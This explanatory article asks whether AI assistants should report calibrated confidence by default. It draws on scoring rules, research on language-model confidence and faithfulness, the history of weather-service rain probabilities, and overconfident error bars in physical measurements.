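# Calibrated uncertainty reporting as a default norm for AI assistants

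## What calibrated uncertainty reporting is

Calibrated uncertainty reporting is the practice of stating claims with a level of confidence that matches how often such claims turn out to be true. Chance-of-rain forecasts are the best-known example. Scientists, doctors, intelligence analysts and climate assessors have also tried to make some form of it routine. AI assistants are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the question now arises whether they should make the practice routine too.

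Suppose a user asks an assistant what year Iceland joined the United Nations. The assistant could give a flat answer, "1946." It could hedge by adding words that lower the stated confidence, as in "I think it was 1946, but I'm not sure." It could state its confidence as a number, as in "1946, and I'm about 70% confident." Or it could abstain by saying "I don't know."

The year is 1946, so the flat answer would have served the user best here. But a flat wrong answer to the next question would look the same to the user. The hedge warns the user, but vaguely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people took the word "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Abstaining avoids an error but also withholds a correct answer. The percentage is the easiest reply to check, but only against a long record, because a single event can refute only a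 forecast of 0% or 100%, as the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff notes in *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012).

### Scoring stated confidence

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. An assistant is overconfident if it is right less often than its stated confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often. Resolution, a separate quality that machine-learning papers usually call discrimination, is how well stated confidence distinguishes true claims from false ones.

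A common way to score both at once is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower score is better. If an assistant answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states 95% every time, each right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong answer adds 0.95² = 0.9025, for an average of 0.2725. If it states 70% every time, the average falls to 0.21. If it states 95% on five answers that are all right, and 45% on the other five, of which two are right, the average falls to 0.1225.

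The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system", meaning issuing a forecast other than the one they believed. If a claim has probability p of being true and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

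Many natural-looking scoring formulas don't give forecasters their best expected score for stating what they believe. If the Brier score used the absolute gap between probability and outcome instead of the squared gap, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

Statisticians can also split the Brier score into three terms. The score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reviews this split, which goes back to meteorology in the 1960s and 1970s. With seven right answers in ten, the base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The three ways of answering then compare as follows.

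| Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all ten | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% on five, 45% on five | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.1225 |

Stating 70% throughout is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because the user can't tell which three answers to doubt. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about any model that always states the base rate. The assistant that sorts its answers into two groups is slightly miscalibrated (its 95% answers are all correct, and its 45% answers are correct 40% of the time), yet it is far more helpful. Brier wrote in 1950 that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful forecasts are, because the most useful ones generally lie near the extremes.

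Researchers who measure only calibration can miss a large loss of accuracy. Resin re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that an earlier paper had ranked best on a calibration measure. The method cut miscalibration by more than 80%, but it also lowered the share of images classified correctly from 95% to 89% on one dataset and from 78% to 48% on a harder one.

Resolution also determines how many correct answers an assistant loses by abstaining. If the assistant in the table's last row declined to answer whenever its confidence fell below 50%, it would make no errors and lose two of its seven right answers. The loss can be much larger. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52%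 of its correct answers. In the simulation, a right answer had a 71% chance of carrying higher confidence than a wrong one; the methods the paper reviews mostly score 70% to 85% on this measure for realistic factual questions. The paper concludes that a model should often give the doubtful answer and mark it as doubtful.

### Where a model's confidence can be read

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, whereas a human forecaster provides only the forecast. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and treat the largest as the model's confidence. A researcher can also ask the same question ten times, and if seven answers agree, the confidence is 70%. A third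 way is to use the confidence the model states in its answer, as a percentage or in words, which the literature calls verbalised confidence.

These readings disagree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared them on 23 openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among answers, worded hedges, and stated percentages. The percentages tended to be multiples of five. Some verbalised confidences fell below 25% on questions with four options, even though a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

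When the researchers had the models answer freely instead of choosing from options, token probabilities lost their advantage. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for worded hedges, both very poor. Terranova and colleagues' explanation is that the probabilities in free text reflect how fluent the wording is. Their models were also small, at 1 to 32 billion parameters, and calibration improved with size, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest assistants.

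Other comparisons have ranked the methods differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study in which stated confidence beat probabilities estimated from samples and another in which agreement among answers beat stated confidence. It also shows that changing the method of measurement can reverse the ranking even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researcher measured confidence. The choice of measure also matters to users, who ordinarily see only the words and numbers in the reply. Many commercial providers do not release token probabilities.

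### Faithful expression

A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal confidence, so its uncertainty reports can be judged on faithfulness as well as calibration. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines expression as faithful when stated confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

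Their measure scores a reply claim by claim. For example, a reply might say that Barack Obama is an American politician and add, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." That reply makes two claims, the first stated flatly and the second hedged. A second model rates how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. The researchers then sample 20 more answers to the same question and treat the share that don't contradict the claim as the first model's internal confidence in it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, averaged over the claims, so needless hedges and missing hedges both lower the score.

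In the Iceland example, if 12 of 20 repeated answers give 1946 and eight give other years, the internal confidence is 0.6. Answering "1946" with no hedge then scores 0.6 for faithfulness, while "1946, about 60% confident" scores 1.

Calibration measures how well an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right, over many answers. Faithfulness measures whether the confidence stated in a single answer matches the model's internal confidence. An assistant can have one without the other. If it wrongly answers 1944 on all 20 tries and states it without hedging, it is still faithful. Yona and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call this an "honest mistake". An assistant that attaches 70% confidence to every answer may be calibrated, if about 70% of them are right, but it is unfaithful on the questions where it gives the same answer every time.

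Experiments support this. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found no consistent link between faithfulness and calibration error. The correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.58, depending on the model. The paper also tested three techniques meant to match confidence to accuracy on four of the models. Two of them cut faithfulness from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.30. The third, temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single fitted number, left faithfulness roughly unchanged or raised it, to at most 0.69.

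The 2026 paper argues that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, since a model can convey how much its answers vary without knowing whether its answer is true. That seems right, but the user wants to know about Iceland, and a faithful report of unfounded certainty doesn't help them. Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge can fix such errors. Measurement is also a concern, because agreement among repeated answers is a proxy for internal uncertainty, and other proxies give different results.

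### What makes a norm a default

Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, describes a norm as a generally accepted standard for behaviour. A default norm is a little stronger, because people expect the behaviour without asking for it and anyone who leaves it out needs a reason. An assistant that gives its confidence only when a user types "how sure are you?" is able to report uncertainty but doesn't do so by default.

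When an assistant reliably follows this norm, readers can take an unhedged answer such as "1946" as a sign of high confidence, so the assistant doesn't need to put a percentage after every sentence. The norm doesn't apply to some tasks, such as writing a story.

Leaving uncertainty out can also be the default, as Hullman documents. Of 612 charts that leading data-journalism outlets and statistical bodies published online in February 2019, 449 invited readers to draw inferences beyond the data. Just 14 showed any uncertainty. Yet when Hullman surveyed 90 people who make charts for others, most thought that charts should show uncertainty more often than they do. That belief was evidently not enough to change the practice. One respondent explained that politicians would not accept charts with uncertainty in them, because other analysts never describe it and a chart that does looks less valid.

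Whether a field has a working norm depends on three separate questions: whether people report uncertainty, whether the reports are accurate, and whether readers use them. A field can succeed on one and fail on the others. A journal can require an interval around every result while its readers look only at the headline figure. An assistant that hedges every sentence reports uncertainty constantly, but the hedges don't show which sentences are likely to be wrong, and users soon learn to ignore them.

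Weather forecasting has a close precedent for this separation. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (it matches what happened) and value (it benefits the people who make decisions with it). Consistency is the same as faithful expression, while quality and value correspond to accuracy and use. Murphy's scheme applies only once a forecast exists, so it leaves out whether anyone reports uncertainty at all, which is where the norm fails in many fields.

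### Why experts hold back

Fischhoff collected the reasons that experts have for keeping their uncertainty to themselves, and answered each.

Some experts feel that a number would be falsely precise, so they may balk at writing "10%" even when they know a risk is small. Fischhoff replies that decision-makers will form some estimate anyway, and without help they must guess. Other experts think the uncertainty is too obvious to mention, but psychology research shows that people routinely overestimate how much of their knowledge others share.

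Experts also expect laypeople to misunderstand them. Fischhoff notes that research finds most people can get the main message from an explicit number. Many laypeople do fail numeracy tests, but he points out that those tests mostly involve abstract calculation. People misread words such as "rare" more often than numbers. On this view, experts often blame the audience for misunderstandings they caused themselves by using a vague word for a vaguely defined event.

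Experts also expect criticism for being candid about uncertainty. Their superiors may reward bravado or waffling instead, and colleagues may resent them for publicising the weak points of the field's methods. Fischhoff accepts that this fear may be realistic. The people who receive the advice therefore have to reward well-calibrated statements and protect the experts who make them.

Finally, some experts are willing to report their uncertainty but do not know how. Not every discipline teaches a standard way to summarize remaining doubts. Medical researchers, for instance, may learn only the basics of statistics and leave the rest to specialists.

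Fischhoff's list comes from an essay, while Hullman surveyed chart-makers. Nearly half of them had meant to show uncertainty in a chart during the previous year and then left it out. Of the 85 who gave reasons, 62% did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 47% lacked the information, 26% did not know how to calculate the uncertainty, and 17% did not want the data to seem questionable. Hullman recruited the sample on Twitter, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and people may be reluctant to admit that they did not want their data to seem questionable. The worry about false precision also came up in interviews, where one designer with statistical training asked "what if I'm wrong?" about putting a number on uncertainty.

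The reasons need different solutions. Training and standard formats help people who don't know how to express their doubts, and testing a message on a few readers can show whether they understand it, but neither helps much when an expert's employer prefers a confident answer.

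## Rain probabilities in public weather forecasts

Forecasters in the United States have given the public a percentage chance of rain since the mid-1960s. Murphy (1998) reports in *The early history of probability forecasts* that a few forecasters were already giving odds and probabilities more than 200 years ago. Historians long credited the idea to W. E. Cooke, who wrote about uncertainty in forecasts in 1906. Cooke was then the Government Astronomer of Western Australia (Hutchison, 1980, *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*).

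In 1920 the US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued rain forecasts for the Pecos Valley as percentages, which C. Hallenbeck described in a paper that year. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks regards the paper as perhaps the first recognisably modern example of probability forecasting, because it tied a numerical probability to a clearly defined event. Glenn Brier argued in a 1944 Weather Bureau paper, which Lyons summarises on a personal blog, that probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and easier to check, and his 1950 score provided a way to check them.

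In the winter of 1949–50, forecasters in Salt Lake City attached confidence levels to their forecasts, with good results. The Travelers Weather Service, a private company in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing rain probabilities in 1955. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports that Weather Bureau offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco issued them as early as 1956 and 1957. After four winters of forecasts in San Francisco, Halbert Root concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities up to two days ahead.

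Forecasters were able to give probabilities well before they did so routinely. In a 1966 passage that Wilks quotes, the meteorologist Edward Epstein wrote that probability statements would have spread much sooner but for doubts about how to use and interpret them. He thought the public had these doubts, and especially meteorologists.

### The Philadelphia trial

The Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office ran one of the last trials before the national programme, from February 1963 to January 1965. Stallard writes in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that forecasters using the old style too often promised rain or no rain, to avoid criticism, when they could not tell which was coming. When they did hedge, one forecaster might use "chance" to mean 50% while another used it for less than 20%.

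Four times a day, the forecaster on duty gave a probability of rain for each coming period, usually 12 hours long. The forecasters mostly used steps of ten percentage points, and the office discouraged 0% and 100% except for the first period. Rain counted if a measurable amount fell at the city's international airport. As a benchmark, the staff calculated from 20 years of records that rain fell in 22.5% of 12-hour periods.

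The table compares forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead with those for 36 to 48 hours ahead. Some counts end in a half because Stallard split the few 15% and 25% forecasts equally between the neighbouring rows.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts, 12–24 hours | Rain followed | Forecasts, 36–48 hours | Rain followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 18 | 89% | 0 | – |
| 90% | 41 | 83% | 1 | 0% |
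| 80% | 35 | 80% | 2 | 100% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% | 10 | 70% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% | 27 | 52% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% | 16 | 31% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% | 30 | 33% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 33% | 46 | 34% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% | 123.5 | 21% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 10% | 190.5 | 16% |
| Under 10% | 781 | 3% | 285 | 7% |

The 1,462 forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead were very well calibrated. Rain followed the 80% forecasts 80% of the time, the 60% forecasts 61% of the time and the 20% forecasts 19% of the time. Some of this exactness is luck, since the forecasters said 80% only 35 times, and with so few cases even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically be off by about seven percentage points. The forecasters look a little overconfident only at 90% and above.

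At longer range the forecasters stayed fairly well calibrated, but their resolution fell sharply. Stallard measured this with a method devised by Frederick Sanders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with the score from stating the base rate every time. Perfect forecasts score 100% on this scale, and base-rate forecasts score 0%. The Philadelphia forecasters scored 53% for the same afternoon, 41% at 12 to 24 hours, 33% at 24 to 36 hours and 5% at 36 to 48 hours. By Sanders's method, 4 points of the 95-point shortfall at 36 to 48 hours came from miscalibration and 91 from lack of resolution.

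The forecasters gave a 70% or higher chance of rain to 38% of the periods that turned out wet when they forecast 12 to 24 hours ahead. That share fell to 18% at 24 to 36 hours and 7% at 36 to 48 hours. They sensibly gave few high probabilities at longer range because they could no longer tell which days warranted them. Someone planning two days ahead therefore got honest forecasts that added little to the base rate.

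Stallard concluded that forecasters should state probabilities more coarsely the further ahead they forecast. Up to 24 hours ahead, they could use steps of ten points, plus 5% and values near 0% and 100%. From 24 to 36 hours, they should say only "more than 80%" at the top of the scale. Beyond 36 hours, the average forecaster could not reliably distinguish chances ten points apart anywhere between 40% and 100%, so the steps should widen to 20 points. Experts often worry that a number will be falsely precise, but an office can check its own record, as in this trial, to find out which differences between numbers are meaningful.

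### The national programme

The Weather Bureau launched its nationwide programme in 1965. That June its director, George Cressman, wrote to the regional directors that nobody knew how far forecasters could reduce their errors. He said that in the meantime they should tell the public how much error to expect, and he thought the most practical way was "through the language of probability". He added that the public would need educating first and some forecasters would need training.

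*Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints Cressman's memo and describes the rehearsal in the western states. From October 1965 to March 1966, six forecast centres and 26 local stations made daily probability forecasts that the Bureau did not release. Under the rules, rain meant at least 0.01 inch in the official gauge during the stated period, and forecasters chose from 13 permitted values between 0% and 100%. The regional office scored the forecasts with a modified Brier score and sent the results to the stations every month. The local stations improved on the base rate by an average of 21% over the first 36 hours and 6% between 36 and 72 hours. The region's first full year of public forecasts began in April 1966.

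Several features of this arrangement helped a numerical norm to work. Everyone had agreed on the gauge and the threshold of a hundredth of an inch, so nobody could argue afterwards about whether it had rained. The outcome was also known within three days, so a forecaster who made several forecasts on every shift built up a long record within months. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail. An AI assistant that answers a question about history does not find out soon afterwards whether it was right.

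Forecasters also routinely received their scores. Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, reviewed the first full year of public forecasts at 43 western stations. At half the stations, forecasts for "today" beat the base rate by at least 44%. For "tomorrow", the median improvement was only 8%, and one station in ten did worse than the base rate. The comparison with the base rate matters because raw Brier scores tended to be lower (better) at dry stations, where rain seldom surprised forecasters.

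Dickey urged every forecaster to compute a personal Brier score and plot stated probabilities against what happened. Forecasters who do this can discover, for example, that they overstate high chances of rain, and can correct the habit. But they cannot learn from their scores which days will be wet. Dickey wrote that this requires closer study of each weather situation, better predictions of the atmosphere's circulation and more knowledge of how rain forms locally. Feedback therefore improves calibration much more readily than resolution.

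The last feature was that a single agency had the authority to set the format. Cressman's staff could have every office forecast the same event, use the same scale of numbers and be scored the same way. A lone forecaster who switched to percentages, like a lone chart-maker who shows uncertainty, would have risked looking less reliable than colleagues. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that both forecasters and the public resisted the programme at first. Within a decade, the evidence suggested that both groups saw the percentages as an integral part of the forecast.

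Canada started much later. In October 1981, a joint task force of radio and television news directors and the federal weather service recommended making rain probabilities a routine part of public forecasts because public demand for them was high. The Atmospheric Environment Service's *Probability of Precipitation a reality* (1982) describes the launch on 5 July 1982 but gives no figures for that demand. A meteorologist in each region recommended which gauges to use for checking the forecasts. The service sent radio stations recorded announcements, wrote a "Rough and Ready User's Guide" for the public, and planned a review in September and a full evaluation the following March.

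### Forecasters who adjusted their numbers

The US programme required forecasters to report probabilities, but could not ensure that those probabilities matched their beliefs. In May and June 1972, Murphy and Winkler surveyed forecasters at the National Weather Service, formerly the Weather Bureau, for *Probability Forecasts* (1974). They sent 1,015 questionnaires and received 689 back. About half of the respondents said that their impression of how the public read the percentages affected their forecasts. Some of these forecasters shifted their numbers towards 0% or 100%, while others shifted them towards the base rate.

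Both adjustments violate what Murphy later called consistency. The Brier score discourages them only weakly. A forecaster who believes 30% and states 20% adds a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 to an expected score of 0.21. Turning a believed 80% into 100% adds 0.04. A forecaster who dreads public complaints may well accept these penalties.

Even so, Wilks describes the calibration of the published forecasts over many years as excellent, citing, among other evidence, samples of about 12,000 forecasts from half of 1980. Perhaps most forecasters shaded their numbers only slightly. The two habits may also have partly cancelled out in the national totals, because one makes forecasts too extreme and the other makes them too cautious.

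Murphy and Winkler wanted a free brochure for the public and more training in probability for forecasters, who showed some confusion themselves. They also suggested that forecasters get used to thinking in probabilities about all their forecasts, even those they would later turn into statements without probabilities.

### What "30%" refers to

Officially, a 30% forecast means a 30% chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at any one point in the forecast area during the stated period. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance of rain somewhere in the area, the share of the area that will get wet, or the share of the day when it will rain.

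A reader who confuses the chance of rain at a point with the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area will be only slightly wrong if the rain is widespread, but badly wrong if it falls in small, scattered showers. Epstein calculated the difference in 1966 for an idealised pattern in which circular patches of rain fall at random over a circular forecast area. Let p be the chance of rain at a point, P the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and Q the size of each patch divided by the size of the area. Wilks gives the relationship as 1 − P = (1 − p)ᵏ, where k = (1 + 1/√Q)². If p is 30% and each patch is a hundred times as large as the forecast area, as in a broad storm system, k is 1.21 and P is about 35%. If each patch is the same size as the area, k is 4 and P is 76%. For the same p, P approaches 100% as the patches get smaller.

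Some meteorologists took the public's confusion as a reason to drop the percentages. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) objected that earlier studies had never checked whether people understood worded forecasts any better than percentages. Those studies had also not tested whether people misunderstood the probability itself or the event it referred to.

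The researchers, who included Baruch Fischhoff, asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, both questions. For a 30% forecast, 39% picked the official event and 56% picked rain somewhere in the area. For the forecast "precipitation is likely today", only 28% picked the official event. The difference is not statistically significant, so the study does not prove that numbers are clearer than words, but it does not suggest that removing the numbers would help either.

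The participants understood the numbers themselves much better. For an 80% forecast, 90% picked the right meaning. For a 20% forecast, 65% picked the correct odds, and most of the others chose "exactly 2 times" in 10, which is nearly right. Two-thirds thought a percentage would be the most useful kind of forecast, while a quarter preferred a verbal one.

Most of the participants were students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper, so they do not represent the public. Pre-tests with about 235 people in four other towns gave broadly similar results, although 51% of that group chose the official event. Murphy and colleagues also noted that official forecasts seldom explained which event the probability referred to, so readers can hardly be blamed for not knowing.

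Many forecasters did not favour the official definition either. Winkler and Murphy report that in the 1972 survey, 40.1% preferred it, 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 14.5% preferred the expected share of the area with rain. Some used these other definitions when preparing their forecasts.

An experiment in St. Louis showed the same difficulty. Over the winter of 1972–73, 14 forecasters gave several kinds of probability on about 770 occasions. Rain at any one point is also rain in the area, so the chance of rain somewhere in the area cannot be lower than the chance at any single point. Yet Murphy and Winkler found that the forecasters put it lower 59 times, and nearly all the rest of the time they repeated their highest figure for a single point. Rain fell somewhere in the area considerably more often than they had forecast.

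Using one gauge also makes forecasters look less skilful than they are. A shower may wet a tenth of the forecast area, but the gauge can only record rain or no rain. Stallard rescored five months of Philadelphia forecasts against ten stations between Baltimore and Newark, and the improvement over the base rate rose from 40% to 55%. The ten-station test also used a different threshold for rain, so the extra stations may not account for the whole gain.

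### The Weather Channel's low percentages

The Weather Channel, a private company, later became a leading source of these probabilities for Americans. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts that the cable network had published on its website between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts covered 42 locations and ran from the same day to nine days ahead. The website did not archive them, so the researchers recorded them daily.

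Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones overstated the chance of rain. The channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23%, and it rained 18% of the time. This gap was wider from April to September.

The researchers counted only rain that fell after they collected each same-day forecast, which left a shorter period in the eastern states. This could somewhat exaggerate the same-day gap. But they scored the next-day forecasts over a full 12 hours and still found poor calibration at 20% and below.

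Bickel and Kim suspect that the problem came from the software the channel's forecasters used to edit its computer-generated forecasts. They had worked closely with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the channel, to understand the process. Forecasters changed the percentage indirectly, by editing the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". An algorithm then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The software classified any chance up to 29% as dry weather, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same.

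Human editing still improved the forecasts overall. Forecasters rarely edited the computer's forecasts more than six days ahead, and the unedited numbers were poor. For eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than simply giving the base rate every time. The researchers recommended a better way to adjust the forecasts and steps of five percentage points, so that the channel could avoid 0% and 100%.

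A popular explanation for the inflated low percentages is that the channel had a commercial reason to overstate small chances of rain, because viewers resent an unexpected soaking more than an unnecessary umbrella. Bickel and Kim neither discuss such a motive nor present evidence of one. Their data can't rule it out, since a deliberate policy of rounding up could also turn 5% into 20%. However, the channel gave a same-day chance of 0% about a quarter of the time, which would be odd if it were trying to avoid surprising viewers with rain. Proof of a motive would have to come from inside the company, for example from its instructions to forecasters or from the people who designed the editing software.

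## Error bars on physical measurements

Physicists now report uncertainty almost automatically. The Particle Data Group's (2026) table of constants gives uncertainties for values that are not exact by definition. On a chart, the uncertainty appears as an error bar, a line extending on either side of the measured value. Rain forecasters acquired the same habit in the 1960s, but physicists lack the quick feedback that helped forecasters keep their numbers accurate, and physicists' error bars have often been too short.

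### What an error bar has to cover

In August 1958, physicists in Ottawa measured the acceleration due to gravity by timing a measuring rule as it fell through an evacuated tube. They dropped it 32 times and got an average of 980.6139 cm/s². In December 1959 they dropped a second rule 32 times and got 980.6124. In *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* (1961), the statistician W. J. Youden used these results to show how much a measurement can depend on one piece of equipment.

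Random error is the scatter among repeated readings. The first rule's readings had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 0.0009. Averaging divides this scatter by the square root of the number of readings, so the average was uncertain by 0.0009/√32, or about 0.00016. The second average was uncertain by about 0.0001. But the two averages differed by 0.0015, roughly eight times the difference expected from random error. The most likely cause is a small fault in the calibration of one or both rules, although something else could have changed in the 16 months between the sessions.

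A fault of this kind is a systematic error, which shifts every reading in the same direction. If the physicists had owned only the first rule, they could have dropped it a million times without finding any sign of the shift in their data. They would have had to estimate the size of the shift from what they knew about the rule and its calibration.

Physicists normally combine the two parts by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root. If the Ottawa team had allowed 0.0010 for the first rule's calibration, the total would have been √(0.00016² + 0.0010²), or about 0.00101. Nearly all of that comes from the calibration allowance, which is a judgement, so more drops would hardly reduce it.

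Experimenters can allow only for causes of error they have thought of. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives the example of the Large Electron Positron collider, where physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson. For the first five years, nobody realised that electric current leaking from a local railway was disturbing the collider's magnetic field.

### From Birge to the international Guide

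Scientists did not always say how accurate their measurements were. When Adrien-Marie Legendre calculated the length of the metre from a survey of the Paris meridian, he gave no assessment of its accuracy. Stigler (1996) suggests in *Statistics and the Question of Standards* that admitting uncertainty would have hurt Legendre's mission of supplying a single standard.

The American physicist Raymond Birge began the modern practice for physical constants in 1929, when he combined the best available measurements into one consistent set of recommended values with uncertainties. An international body, the Committee on Data for Science and Technology (CODATA), published its first set in 1973 and still updates it. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plots the recommended values of the Planck constant from 1941 onwards. The values converge and the error bars shrink, but several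 times, including between 1950 and 1952, the value changed so much that the old and new error bars did not overlap.

Metrologists, who specialise in measurement, set out common rules in the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which distinguishes two ways of evaluating an uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses the spread of repeated readings, as with the 32 drops. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as knowledge of how an instrument behaves. Experimenters express both as a "standard uncertainty", equivalent to one standard deviation, so that they can combine them, and may then multiply the total by a coverage factor. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a range of one standard uncertainty either side of the measured value should contain the true value about 68% of the time, and a coverage factor of two raises this to about 95%.

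Metrologists have changed how they define uncertainty. An international vocabulary of 1984 defined it as an estimate of the range in which the true value lies. Grégis objects that experimenters cannot check their results against a true value they do not know, and that the ranges given for the Planck constant cannot all have contained its true value. The Guide refers more cautiously to values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017) trace this change to the effort to assign probabilities to systematic errors, which led metrologists to treat measurement results as degrees of belief.

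As with a forecaster's 70%, researchers can check such error bars only by counting how often later, better measurements fall inside the stated range.

### How often results fell outside

Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, used a "surprise index", the share of new results lying more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the earlier result. A range of that width should work as a 98% interval, so about 2% of new results should fall outside it. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, summarise the share Henrion and Fischhoff found as between about 10% and 40%.

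The 2% benchmark assumes that the new result is far more precise than the old one. If both were equally uncertain, even correct error bars would produce a surprise about 10% of the time. This could partly explain the lower end of the range, but not a rate of 40%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also report that when researchers ask experts and laypeople for 98% ranges on checkable quantities, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside. Physicists using formal error analysis were sometimes about as overconfident as people estimating from memory.

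Youden listed an especially bad series of 15 values for the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, published between 1895 and 1961. The first was 93.28 million miles, with a stated range of 93.20 to 93.35. The second was 92.83, with a range of 92.79 to 92.87, and the third was 92.91. Stigler reprints the full list, in which none of the 14 later values falls within the range given by its immediate predecessor. If the measurements were equally precise, about half should have fallen within that range, even if it covered only one standard deviation either side.

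A new value can fall outside the old range because the new value is wrong, so comparing the ranges with the modern figure is fairer. Astronomers have since fixed the astronomical unit at about 92.956 million miles. Only two of Youden's 15 ranges contain it, one from 1950 and one from 1961.

Youden's figures for the speed of light look little better. Cherry notes in *Measurement Error*, a teaching sheet based on Youden's work, that 24 measurements made over about 30 years spanned 3.5 km/s, although half of the claimed errors were well under 0.5 km/s.

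These series might be unusual, since people who write about overconfidence look for striking cases. Bailey's much larger study covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²). This method allows for error in both measurements and doesn't require knowing the true value. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than one, two, three and five combined uncertainties.

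| Measurements | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Expected under a normal curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

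In physics the first column is close to what it should be, and Bailey concludes that researchers judge the usual size of their errors fairly well. The last columns are much further off. Under a normal curve, two results should almost never disagree by more than five times their combined uncertainty, yet in particle physics about one pair in 40 does. A physicist's error bar is therefore a decent guide to ordinary errors but a very poor guide to how likely a large one is.

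Measurements of the fundamental constants did worse than those of particle properties, despite the effort physicists put into them. The gravitational constant, G, accounts for part of this, and extreme disagreements are less common when it is excluded. Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* reports that physicists still know G only to about one part in a few thousand.

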